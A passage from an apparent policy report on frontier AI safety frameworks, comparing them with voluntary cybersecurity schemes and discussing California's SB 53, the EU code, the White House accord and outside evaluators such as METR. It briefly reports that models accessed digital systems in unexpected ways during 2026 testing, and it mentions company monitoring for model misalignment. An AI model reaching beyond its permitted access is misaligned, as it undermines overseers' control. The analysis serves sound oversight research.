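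The middle category had a large effect on the lenient rate, which fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore fairly clear that companies failed to spell out most of their changes, but much less clear how many they left out entirely.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company describes its changes section by section, splitting a section into more commitments makes the company look less forthcoming. When Zhu counted whole sections and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. The study also doesn't show whether 64% is unusual, because nobody has measured the same thing for safety policies in other industries.

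The twelve revisions also exclude all five for which Anthropic published a redline. Zhu checked one of these separately, the change to version 3.1, and found that it weakened four commitments and added one. Another, the change to version 3.2 in April 2026, strengthened the policy by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Counting every revision could therefore raise or lower the share of weakenings.

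### Does looser text mean weaker testing?

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may loosen a commitment because it learned that the original was badly designed. It may also strengthen its internal work while simplifying what it publishes. For example, Anthropic's move from a three-month to a six-month testing interval counts as a weakening under Zhu's rules, but it may well have improved the tests.

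Other companies kept testing after they weakened their written commitments. Three months after OpenAI made third-party evaluation discretionary, it had SecureBio and other outside experts test ChatGPT agent for biological risks. Google DeepMind removed the "2x" from its threshold, but a year later it published measurements of whether AI was accelerating its research.

The weaker text gave Google more discretion over how to interpret its results. The old threshold was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, so an outsider could have asked Google whether it had been crossed. Under the new wording, Google can publish the same measurements and decide for itself whether the acceleration is "substantial". Learning from testing is also a much stronger justification for changing rules about method than rules about consequences. Testers may discover that a deadline or a set of questions was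 badly chosen, but a poor test is not in itself a reason to give outside evaluators less frequent access or to be vaguer about what would stop a release.

The revisions that followed Anthropic's version 3.0 only partly support the worry at GovAI that other companies would weaken their commitments too. In Google DeepMind's next version, strengthened commitments outnumbered weakened ones ten to six, and in Meta's the two were almost equal. At Naver and xAI, weakened commitments outnumbered strengthened ones by more than two to one. But both companies had already been less specific than Anthropic in most respects, and xAI had weakened its framework well before Anthropic did, so there is little reason to think either was following Anthropic's example.

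## What happened when cybersecurity relied on voluntary frameworks?

AI developers' frameworks are only a few years old, so their long-term effects are still unknown, but cybersecurity has a longer record. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, nine years before its AI framework. Auditors and researchers have since tried to find out who used it and whether such measures improved security.

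### What the Cybersecurity Framework asks of a firm

In 2013, the US president ordered NIST to write the framework for critical infrastructure such as banks, power companies and water utilities. The version that auditors examined divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These break down into 23 categories and 108 subcategories, each describing an outcome. One outcome is that the firm analyses suspicious events to understand what attackers were after and how they worked. NIST points to existing technical standards that show how to achieve each outcome.

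A firm writes a "current profile" of the outcomes it already achieves and a "target profile" of those it wants, then plans how to close the gap. As with NIST's AI framework, the firm sets its own target. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial", where it reacts informally to problems, to "adaptive".

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and a 2014 law required it to review the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) cites NIST's count of about 1.6 million downloads by October 2021, but finding out how many firms had put the framework into practice was much harder.

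### Who was using it?

The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns each to one or two of nine federal agencies. In 2018, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that none of the nine agencies had measured how far organisations in its sectors had implemented the framework, and recommended that they all develop ways to do so. Two agencies had developed them by early 2020. By November 2021, agencies had determined adoption in three of the 16 sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing to measure it in the other nine.

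The three successes are less impressive than they sound, because in two of them the organisations had no choice.

| Sector | Was it voluntary? | What the agency counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | No, contracts required a related NIST standard | Contracts that contained the clause | About 95% in June 2020 |
| Government facilities | No, a presidential order of 2017 required it | Federal agencies' reports on their own risks | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk in 2018 |
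| Water and wastewater | Yes | Utilities that took part in an assessment | 146 of 264 eligible utilities |

The defence figure counts contracts that required companies to protect their systems, so it is weak evidence of how many companies did. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the department was not consistently checking whether they did. The government figure is more informative because it covers agencies that were doing badly. It also shows that an order to use the framework, three years after it appeared, did not quickly produce good security.

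Elsewhere, the agencies depended on firms' willingness to answer. The Department of Homeland Security surveyed small and medium-sized technology businesses, and 63 of the 100 that replied used the framework. These businesses also belonged to other sectors. Each of the department's eight sectors contains thousands of businesses, but none had more than 40 respondents. The Agriculture Department sent questions to about 350 representatives of its sector and received too few replies to use.

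Eight of the nine agencies told GAO that they could not get useful information on improvements because the framework was voluntary and firms had no duty to report any. Treasury officials added that banks and other financial firms focus on what their regulators require and were unlikely to implement the framework unless it was mandatory. A voluntary framework can therefore let firms choose both whether to use it and whether to tell anyone.

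Five agencies described a problem with attributing results to the framework, which better reporting would not solve. Energy Department officials pointed out that if a tool installed under the framework stops an attack, the firm cannot tell whether to credit the framework or the tool. The firm might have bought the tool without the framework.

### Why the volunteers looked so good

Two of GAO's findings seem to show that the framework worked. The first comes from the 146 water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered utilities a voluntary security assessment, helped them write a plan and assessed them twice more. The utilities reported carrying out 38% of the framework's recommended activities at the start and 50% by the end. That is an increase of 12 percentage points, or about 32% relative to the starting figure. GAO put the 32% in its summary, where readers could mistake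 it for the share of utilities that improved or for a rise of 32 percentage points.

The gain may well be real, but it is weak evidence about water utilities in general. These 146 had asked for help with cybersecurity, so they were probably more worried about it, or better able to act, than the others. They had also completed all three assessments, so the comparison leaves out any utility that lost interest after the first. The EPA had no comparison group of utilities that received no help. Even for these volunteers, the figures can't separate the effect of the framework from that of an adviser who visits, writes a plan and comes back to check. After this help, they were still carrying out only half of the recommended activities.

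For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), auditors interviewed 12 organisations in six sectors. All 12 were using the framework fully or in part, and all reported benefits, such as identifying risks better. Because the auditors interviewed only users, they couldn't tell from the interviews whether organisations without the framework had improved as much, or how many firms had tried it and given up.

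An Energy Department survey suggests that the interviews' result of twelve out of twelve was unrepresentative. Of 57 people in the energy sector who answered questions about using the framework, 12 reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in managing risk and 7 in responding to incidents. At most 30 people, or 53%, reported any of these improvements. The survey had its own selection problem, since people with no interest in the framework had little reason to reply, but its results were still much more mixed than those of the interviews.

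The framework had one fairly clear effect on measurement, giving government agencies a common list to measure against. The EPA built its assessments on the five functions, and the White House budget office used them to compare federal agencies. A shared list can show that a utility has gone from 38% to 50%, but not why.

### What the agencies know now

In 2020, GAO made nine recommendations asking the lead agencies to collect and report improvements. It has since closed seven as implemented, and two remain open. The Energy Department reported in April 2026 that it relied on indirect signs such as voluntary self-assessments, but by June it had not given GAO any documents showing this. According to GAO, the department also had not shown by January 2026 how widely energy companies use leading practices against ransomware. The Treasury still maintains that it has no power to make financial firms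 answer.

GAO can close a measurement recommendation even when the agency still does not know the result. In January 2025, eleven years after NIST published the framework, the Agriculture Department determined that the extent of adoption in the food and agriculture sector was unknown, because firms had little information to give and were unwilling to share it. It reached the same conclusion about improvements. GAO nevertheless closed the recommendation on improvements as implemented, reasoning that the department had consulted its sector and now understood the limits of its data.

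Some of the other closures rest on better evidence. Homeland Security scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that enrol in a free service. It found that the average number of weaknesses attackers were known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. A scan is harder to influence than a questionnaire because it checks the systems themselves. But these organisations had also volunteered, and the fall could have had other causes, such as software makers fixing flaws faster.

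In some sectors the government stopped relying on voluntary compliance. After criminals attacked the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to report incidents and test whether their protections worked. It issued orders for railways that December. By 2026, the Government Accountability Office was asking industry where binding federal cybersecurity rules overlapped.

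### Did security technology prevent breaches in hospitals?

Agencies could rarely connect the framework to fewer attacks, so the best evidence on outcomes comes from a study of hospitals' security purchases. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined whether hospitals that bought more security technology suffered fewer data breaches, and whether the effect depended on how seriously they adopted it. The study followed between 3,998 and 5,882 US hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, roughly 80% of the country's total.

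The researchers counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. They found 938 breaches in public databases, counting each hospital affected in a given year, so a breach at a hospital chain counted as a breach at every member hospital. On average over the whole period, about 2% of hospitals had a breach each year.

No database records which hospitals were symbolic adopters, meaning that they bought technology for appearance without building it into their daily work. The researchers therefore inferred which ones were in two steps.

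1. They fitted a statistical model that assumes two hidden groups of hospitals, each with its own trend in the likelihood of a breach. The model gives every hospital a probability of belonging to each group, based on its record of breaches.
2. They then checked which kinds of hospital tended to fall into the group whose breaches rose steeply. Theories of decoupling had led them to expect symbolic adoption in hospitals that were older, smaller, run for profit, religious, in small chains, or slow to try new technology. All six predictions came out right, so they labelled this group symbolic and the other substantive. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic, but these turned out to be mostly substantive.

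More security technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group. The table shows how much each additional technology added to the model's log-odds of a breach, defined as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a breach probability *p*. The last column is the 2005 figure plus eight years of change.

| Hospitals | In 2005 | Change each year | Implied for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
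| Substantive | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Symbolic | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Among substantive hospitals in 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a breach (*e* to the power 0.38). This link did not grow significantly over time. Symbolic hospitals showed no clear link at first, but one developed over the years. Angst and colleagues conclude that symbolic adoption makes security spending less effective, and that substantive adoption helps mainly by keeping things from getting worse.

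That conclusion depends heavily on the yearly change. By 2013, the implied link between extra technology and breaches was still somewhat stronger among the substantive hospitals (0.54, compared with 0.36 in the symbolic group), but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the groups reliably. The groups differ much more clearly in overall risk. For hospitals with an average amount of technology, the model's estimated yearly chance of a breach was 1.5 percentage points higher in the symbolic group in 2006 and 38 points higher in 2013. Since only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, the symbolic group must have been small, probably less than a tenth of hospitals.

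### What the hospital study can't show

Nobody checked whether staff at these hospitals used the technology. The researchers sorted hospitals by their breaches, so the symbolic group had more of them partly by construction. The evidence that the "symbolic" label is right comes from the second step, and it has other possible explanations. An old, small hospital in a small chain may take security seriously but lack the money to replace outdated computers. There would still be a gap between owning a technology and benefiting from it, but more funding might close it better than more commitment. The result for teaching hospitals also weakens the test, because the researchers explained it only after seeing it.

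The table is not evidence that firewalls cause breaches. The researchers suggest that hospitals which advertise their security may attract hackers, or that those with more technology have more data worth stealing. To check whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches, they compared purchases in one year with breaches in another, and the results barely changed. Another plausible explanation is that hospitals with better monitoring find more of their breaches, since the study covers only reported ones. By one estimate the researchers cite, hospitals discover just one breach in ten.

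The study also examined purchases rather than a voluntary framework, and federal law already required hospitals to have some security. It is relevant to AI mainly because counting what an organisation had installed was a poor guide to how safe it was. Counting how many evaluations a developer runs could mislead in the same way.

### Voluntary and required spending

A second study of hospitals is more favourable to voluntary action. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares security technology that hospitals bought before a breach with technology they bought afterwards. The sample covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* The researchers used a Cox model to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the rate at which hospitals suffered breaches.

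Hospitals' early security purchases were associated with lower breach rates than purchases made in reaction to a breach, and were more cost-effective. Early purchases helped less when hospitals were under outside pressure, such as a legal requirement. Kwon and Johnson infer that security spending is more effective when an organisation chooses it than when others impose it.

This finding is the most direct support in the cybersecurity literature for leaving safety practices to companies. A hospital that chooses its own protections can pick those that suit its systems, while a regulated one may buy whatever is on the regulator's list. But selection could also explain the result, because hospitals that buy security without being told to probably have competent staff and managers who care about it, and would get more out of any technology. A legal requirement also reaches careless hospitals,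 which lowers the average benefit even if the requirement prevents breaches. The finding therefore doesn't show that hospitals would be safer without the requirement.

The two hospital studies are also hard to reconcile, because one associates early investment with fewer breaches and the other associates more technology with more breaches. Part of the difference may come from the data. Between 2005 and 2010, Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues counted 515, mainly because they included every hospital in an affected chain. The studies also examine different things, since a hospital can own a lot of technology because it planned ahead or because it has just had a breach. Both found, however, that how an organisation came to adopt a security measure matters as well as whether the measure is in place.

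### A scheme with a short list

The British government took a more prescriptive approach. Cyber Essentials, which it launched in June 2014, certifies that an organisation has basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection against malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation completes a questionnaire that an outside assessor reviews. For the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year, and 31,294 organisations earned one in the year to February 2024.

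Because the list is short and specific, researchers can check whether the controls work. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for Britain's technology department (DSIT), cites a 2015 study of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls dealt with 99% of them, and without the controls none was dealt with. In a later study of 20 smaller firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29%. Neither study shows whether the certificate caused anyone to adopt the controls.

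Insurance claims are more persuasive than a survey because they come closer to measuring outcomes. A claim costs the insurer money, whatever the customer thinks of its own security. According to the evaluation, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* put the difference at 92%, based on later insurance data. But careful firms may be more likely to seek certification and less likely to claim. If careful firms claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%, and only the careful ones get certified, certified firms will make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate does nothing.

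Users of the scheme believed they would have been careful anyway. The evaluators asked 534 current and former certificate holders how far they would have put each set of controls in place without the scheme, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Taken literally, this means the scheme changed little beyond the paperwork. But DSIT warns that people may overestimate what they would have done. For example, an interviewee from a large company said certification had drawn attention to 500 to 600 machines near the end of their working lives, which nobody would otherwise have been monitoring.

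The evaluators also surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% met only some of the five sets of basic controls. The sample is small, and some organisations may have had good reasons to manage without a control, but the result suggests that a list of specific measures can catch gaps that a standard for management processes misses. This is especially relevant to general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

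Cyber Essentials is also not fully voluntary. The government has required it for some contracts since 2014, and 35% of users named this as their main reason for first becoming certified, making it the most common reason. Users also reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required a certificate. St James's Place, a wealth management company, required its partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports around 80% fewer security incidents as a result. Selection is a weaker explanation here because the partner firms didn't choose for themselves. But this is one company's success story, promoted by the body that oversees the scheme, and the reported drop followed a requirement rather than a voluntary choice.

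### Why the evaluators did not count breaches

The evaluators decided not to judge the security scheme by breaches, because many organisations had never had a serious attack and those that had might not admit it. Earlier research had also found that 50% of certificate holders knew of an attempt to attack them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never held a certificate. The evaluators took this as a sign that certified organisations notice more attacks, since a certificate is unlikely to attract them.

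The evaluation therefore depends mainly on opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection. The respondents were not a random sample. Many received the survey from the companies that had certified them, and the response rate is unknown. Only 6% of the organisations telephoned for the comparison group took part. Those that did were about as confident in their security as certificate holders, which suggests that confidence is a poor measure of protection. Although the controls work and the scheme has tens of thousands of users, the government could not cleanly separate the scheme's effect from differences between the organisations that join and those that don't.

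### How far does this carry over to AI?

Cybersecurity should be an easier test for voluntary frameworks than catastrophic risk from AI, because researchers can check the results against events. The hospital study had 938 breaches in about 47,000 hospital-years. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If *n* independent company-years pass without an event, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly rates above roughly 3 / *n*. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, so three uneventful years at all of them would make 60 company-years. That record would still be compatible with an alarming yearly risk of 5% at each company.

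Insurers can't fill this gap either. They can compare certified and uncertified firms on cybersecurity because ordinary attacks lead to many claims of moderate size. A disaster that has never happened produces no claims, and insurers would struggle to price one large enough to bankrupt them. AI developers also have a weaker incentive to prevent such a disaster. A company with bad security suffers much of the harm from a breach, whereas most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on people who had no dealings with the AI developer.

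AI tests are also less settled than cybersecurity checks. Engineers broadly agree that a firm should install security updates, and can check whether it has. There is no similar agreement on which biology questions show that a model could help a novice make a weapon, or on how much elicitation is enough. The 2015 study could compare five sets of controls with a list of 200 known weaknesses. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give models a hidden ability and count how often a developer's tests find it. That would show whether testers can detect such an ability, though not whether the ability would lead to a disaster.

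Adoption is easier to check in AI than in cybersecurity because far fewer companies are involved. American agencies struggled to count adopters because each sector contained thousands of firms, many of them small and unaware of the framework. Only a dozen or so companies publish frontier safety frameworks, so anyone can list them and an auditor could realistically visit them all. Outsiders therefore know little about frontier testing mainly because they lack access, which is easier to fix than a shortage of auditors.

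How closely AI resembles cybersecurity also depends on the risk. The resemblance is very close for protecting model weights, which is ordinary cybersecurity with an unusually valuable target, and developers could adopt proven controls now. Biased decisions and leaks of personal data happen often enough for researchers to count at least some of them. A short compulsory list like Cyber Essentials would be riskier for biological weapons and loss of control, because the chosen tests might be poor proxies for the danger.

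## Do legal duties or outside reviewers change what is measured?

In cybersecurity, some American regulators stopped waiting for firms to act voluntarily and issued binding orders, and the stricter Cyber Essentials certificate requires a tester to examine a firm's systems. AI policy moved toward both legal duties and outside review in 2026. California now requires the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks, and outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

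### What California requires

Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". The National Law Review describes these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires each of these companies to publish a framework that covers ten subjects. They include how the company assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews test results before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The law doesn't name any tests or set any thresholds, but it requires each company to comply with its own framework. Before 2026, skipping a promised test would have been decoupling, which was embarrassing but not illegal. It is now illegal too,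 and companies can face monetary penalties, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill.

Other duties in the statute don't depend on what the company chose to promise:

- By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Google's delay with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule today.
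- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. This covers models that the public never sees.
- It must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.
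- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

A false claim to have run a test now carries a legal risk, so outsiders have more reason to believe a developer that says it ran one. The law does much less to improve the quality of testing. A company can comply more easily with a thin framework than with a thorough one, and a precise promise is now riskier than a vague one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to carry out the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

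A company can also meet the duty to justify a revision to its framework without listing everything it changed. This may be one reason Zhu found no fall in silent changes after the law took effect.

The summary of the Carnegie report, published in November 2026, treats California as still beginning implementation and mentions no penalties, so it is hard to predict how strictly the state will interpret a framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company might say it had honestly misread its own ambiguous text. But the statute's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements, not its duty to comply.

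### What the European code adds

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it and submit it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

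| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Company describes how it assesses its own thresholds, and must follow the description | Up-to-date evaluations of specified risks, with elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do |
| Outside testers | Company discloses how far it used them | Expected, with exceptions, such as when the company can't find qualified ones |
| Disclosure | Public summary of tests and results by release | Detailed report on each model to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
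| Revision | Yearly review; new text and justification within 30 days of a material change | Yearly review; updates to the AI Office |

The code therefore goes further than SB 53 on how companies test, including elicitation. Under the code, an official body also receives a detailed account that the public doesn't get. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It says the European rules apply to smaller models and cover more risks, including large-scale manipulation, than any current US state law.

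The code may have led Google to change its framework. Google added its critical level for harmful manipulation two months after the code appeared. But the company had already tested for persuasion, so the code may have influenced what it counted as dangerous more than what it tested. The code also provides little evidence about the effect of enforcement, since the European Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin only in August 2026.

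CSIS found that the strictest American bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice had become law. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York dropped the requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, although Illinois has since adopted it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts Senate proposal would require independent assessments of catastrophic risk every four months.

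A law that copies what the leading companies already do is unlikely to change their testing much. It could still stop them from testing less later and force a large developer that had lagged behind to catch up.

### Anthropic's second framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The company said in its announcement that this would be its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy.

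A company that keeps both a binding document and a voluntary one has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them isn't illegal, so the binding document may be less demanding. Anthropic says it keeps both because the voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. That is reasonable, since few companies would experiment with ambitious promises if every one were enforceable. But it also means that the law may not cover some of the promises that matter most.

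The compliance framework is broader in some respects, though narrower in others. It covers cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold like those for weapons and automated research. It also includes nuclear and radiological threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control, a tiered system for evaluating models, and the protection of model weights. A longer list of risks doesn't mean better tests, however. The more important comparison is what each document commits the company to do when a model reaches a dangerous level.

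Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company openly dropped its promise to pause, which was in its voluntary policy. If the law covers only the compliance framework, the duty to justify material changes wouldn't have applied unless that framework contained the same promise.

### What different reviewers can see

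Outsiders can test a model, check whether its developer followed its framework, or examine the developer's internal evidence. These three tasks require different access and answer different questions, although people often call them all "audits".

| Check | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The model itself, preferably without refusals and with its reasoning visible | Whether the model is more capable than the developer's tests suggested, a sign of weak methods (level three) |
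| Reviewing compliance | The policy, dated test records, records of decisions, and staff | Whether promised tests ran (level two) and promised consequences followed (level four) |
| Assessing internal evidence | Private reports, raw results, training data and staff | How well the developer tested (level three), whether the results support its conclusions, and sometimes how it used them (level four) |

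Reviewers need none of this access for the first level, what the policy says, because the text is public. In practice, they often combine these methods. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and had ten business days of access to a version whose reasoning it could read. METR ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

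Government testers can do similar work and may know things that private evaluators don't, such as details of classified threats. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Center's results could reveal a dangerous ability that the developer missed, but they wouldn't show whether the developer had run the tests in its own framework.

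A compliance review has the opposite limitation. Power argues that auditors drift towards whatever is easy to check, and this objection could apply, for example, to Anthropic's planned yearly check of procedure.

Outside reviewers who see internal evidence can criticise a developer's measurements. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

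Some reviews are much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can find a bad argument in it, but can't easily discover a test that the company left out.

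An outside review that METR published in October also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The same month, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

### How fast is research at Anthropic?

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was much more thorough. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers who could explain them. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

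Most of the team supported the estimate that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled since October 2025, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. One source of evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

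METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If progress has doubled and the contributions simply add up, the other 20% means that progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up by less than that, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

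The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

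Anthropic's policy sets its research threshold at a doubling of progress. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public sentence gave Anthropic's best guess but left out that the company couldn't rule out the opposite. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

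This is unusually good evidence about how a framework affects measurement. Anthropic had made the measurement and apparently been candid about the uncertainty in private. The weakness was in what it told outsiders, and only a reviewer with access to both versions could find it. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it didn't want confidential information to help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

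Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them by saying the removed material was commercially sensitive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report.

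Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might well help competitors do the same, which could make the risk worse. It is also convenient, since a company would want to hide the same information for purely commercial reasons. SB 53 partly addresses this for documents that developers publish to comply with it. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A regulator could later check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or something embarrassing.

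### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it gives outside auditors a continuing role. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

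The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they then agreed to.

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, appointed an outside auditor, and published a timetable for technical controls |
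| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The problem is real, since models did this during testing in 2026. But the companies will write the standards, and the auditors are due a month before the standards are. A company could also meet every deadline without completing an audit because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

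Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring in outsiders before they signed the accord. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture would also act as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presented the agreements as part of carrying out the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less access than Altman had promised.

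The selection problem in studies of earlier pledges therefore applies here too. An outside audit at Anthropic in 2027 would be weak evidence that the accord worked, because the company had arranged one anyway. An audit at a signatory that had made no such plans would be much better evidence.

### Can auditors do this work?

Critics doubt that auditors who work inside a company will stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that auditors with a badge and a desk start to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

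But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Giving auditors that access without also creating the friendships he worries about is hard. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, which addresses money better than friendship. METR's November findings are somewhat reassuring, because its staff had spent weeks talking to Anthropic's researchers and still said the company had understated an important result.

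The small number of experts makes independence harder to maintain. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its contributors has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the Californian office that receives developers' risk summaries. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who may want a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would require far more people than the field now has.

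The critics also worry about redactions. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replied that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The November assessment supports Amodei, because METR published its unfavourable conclusion, but it also supports Chiodo's concern about withheld material when it comes to the evidence behind that conclusion.

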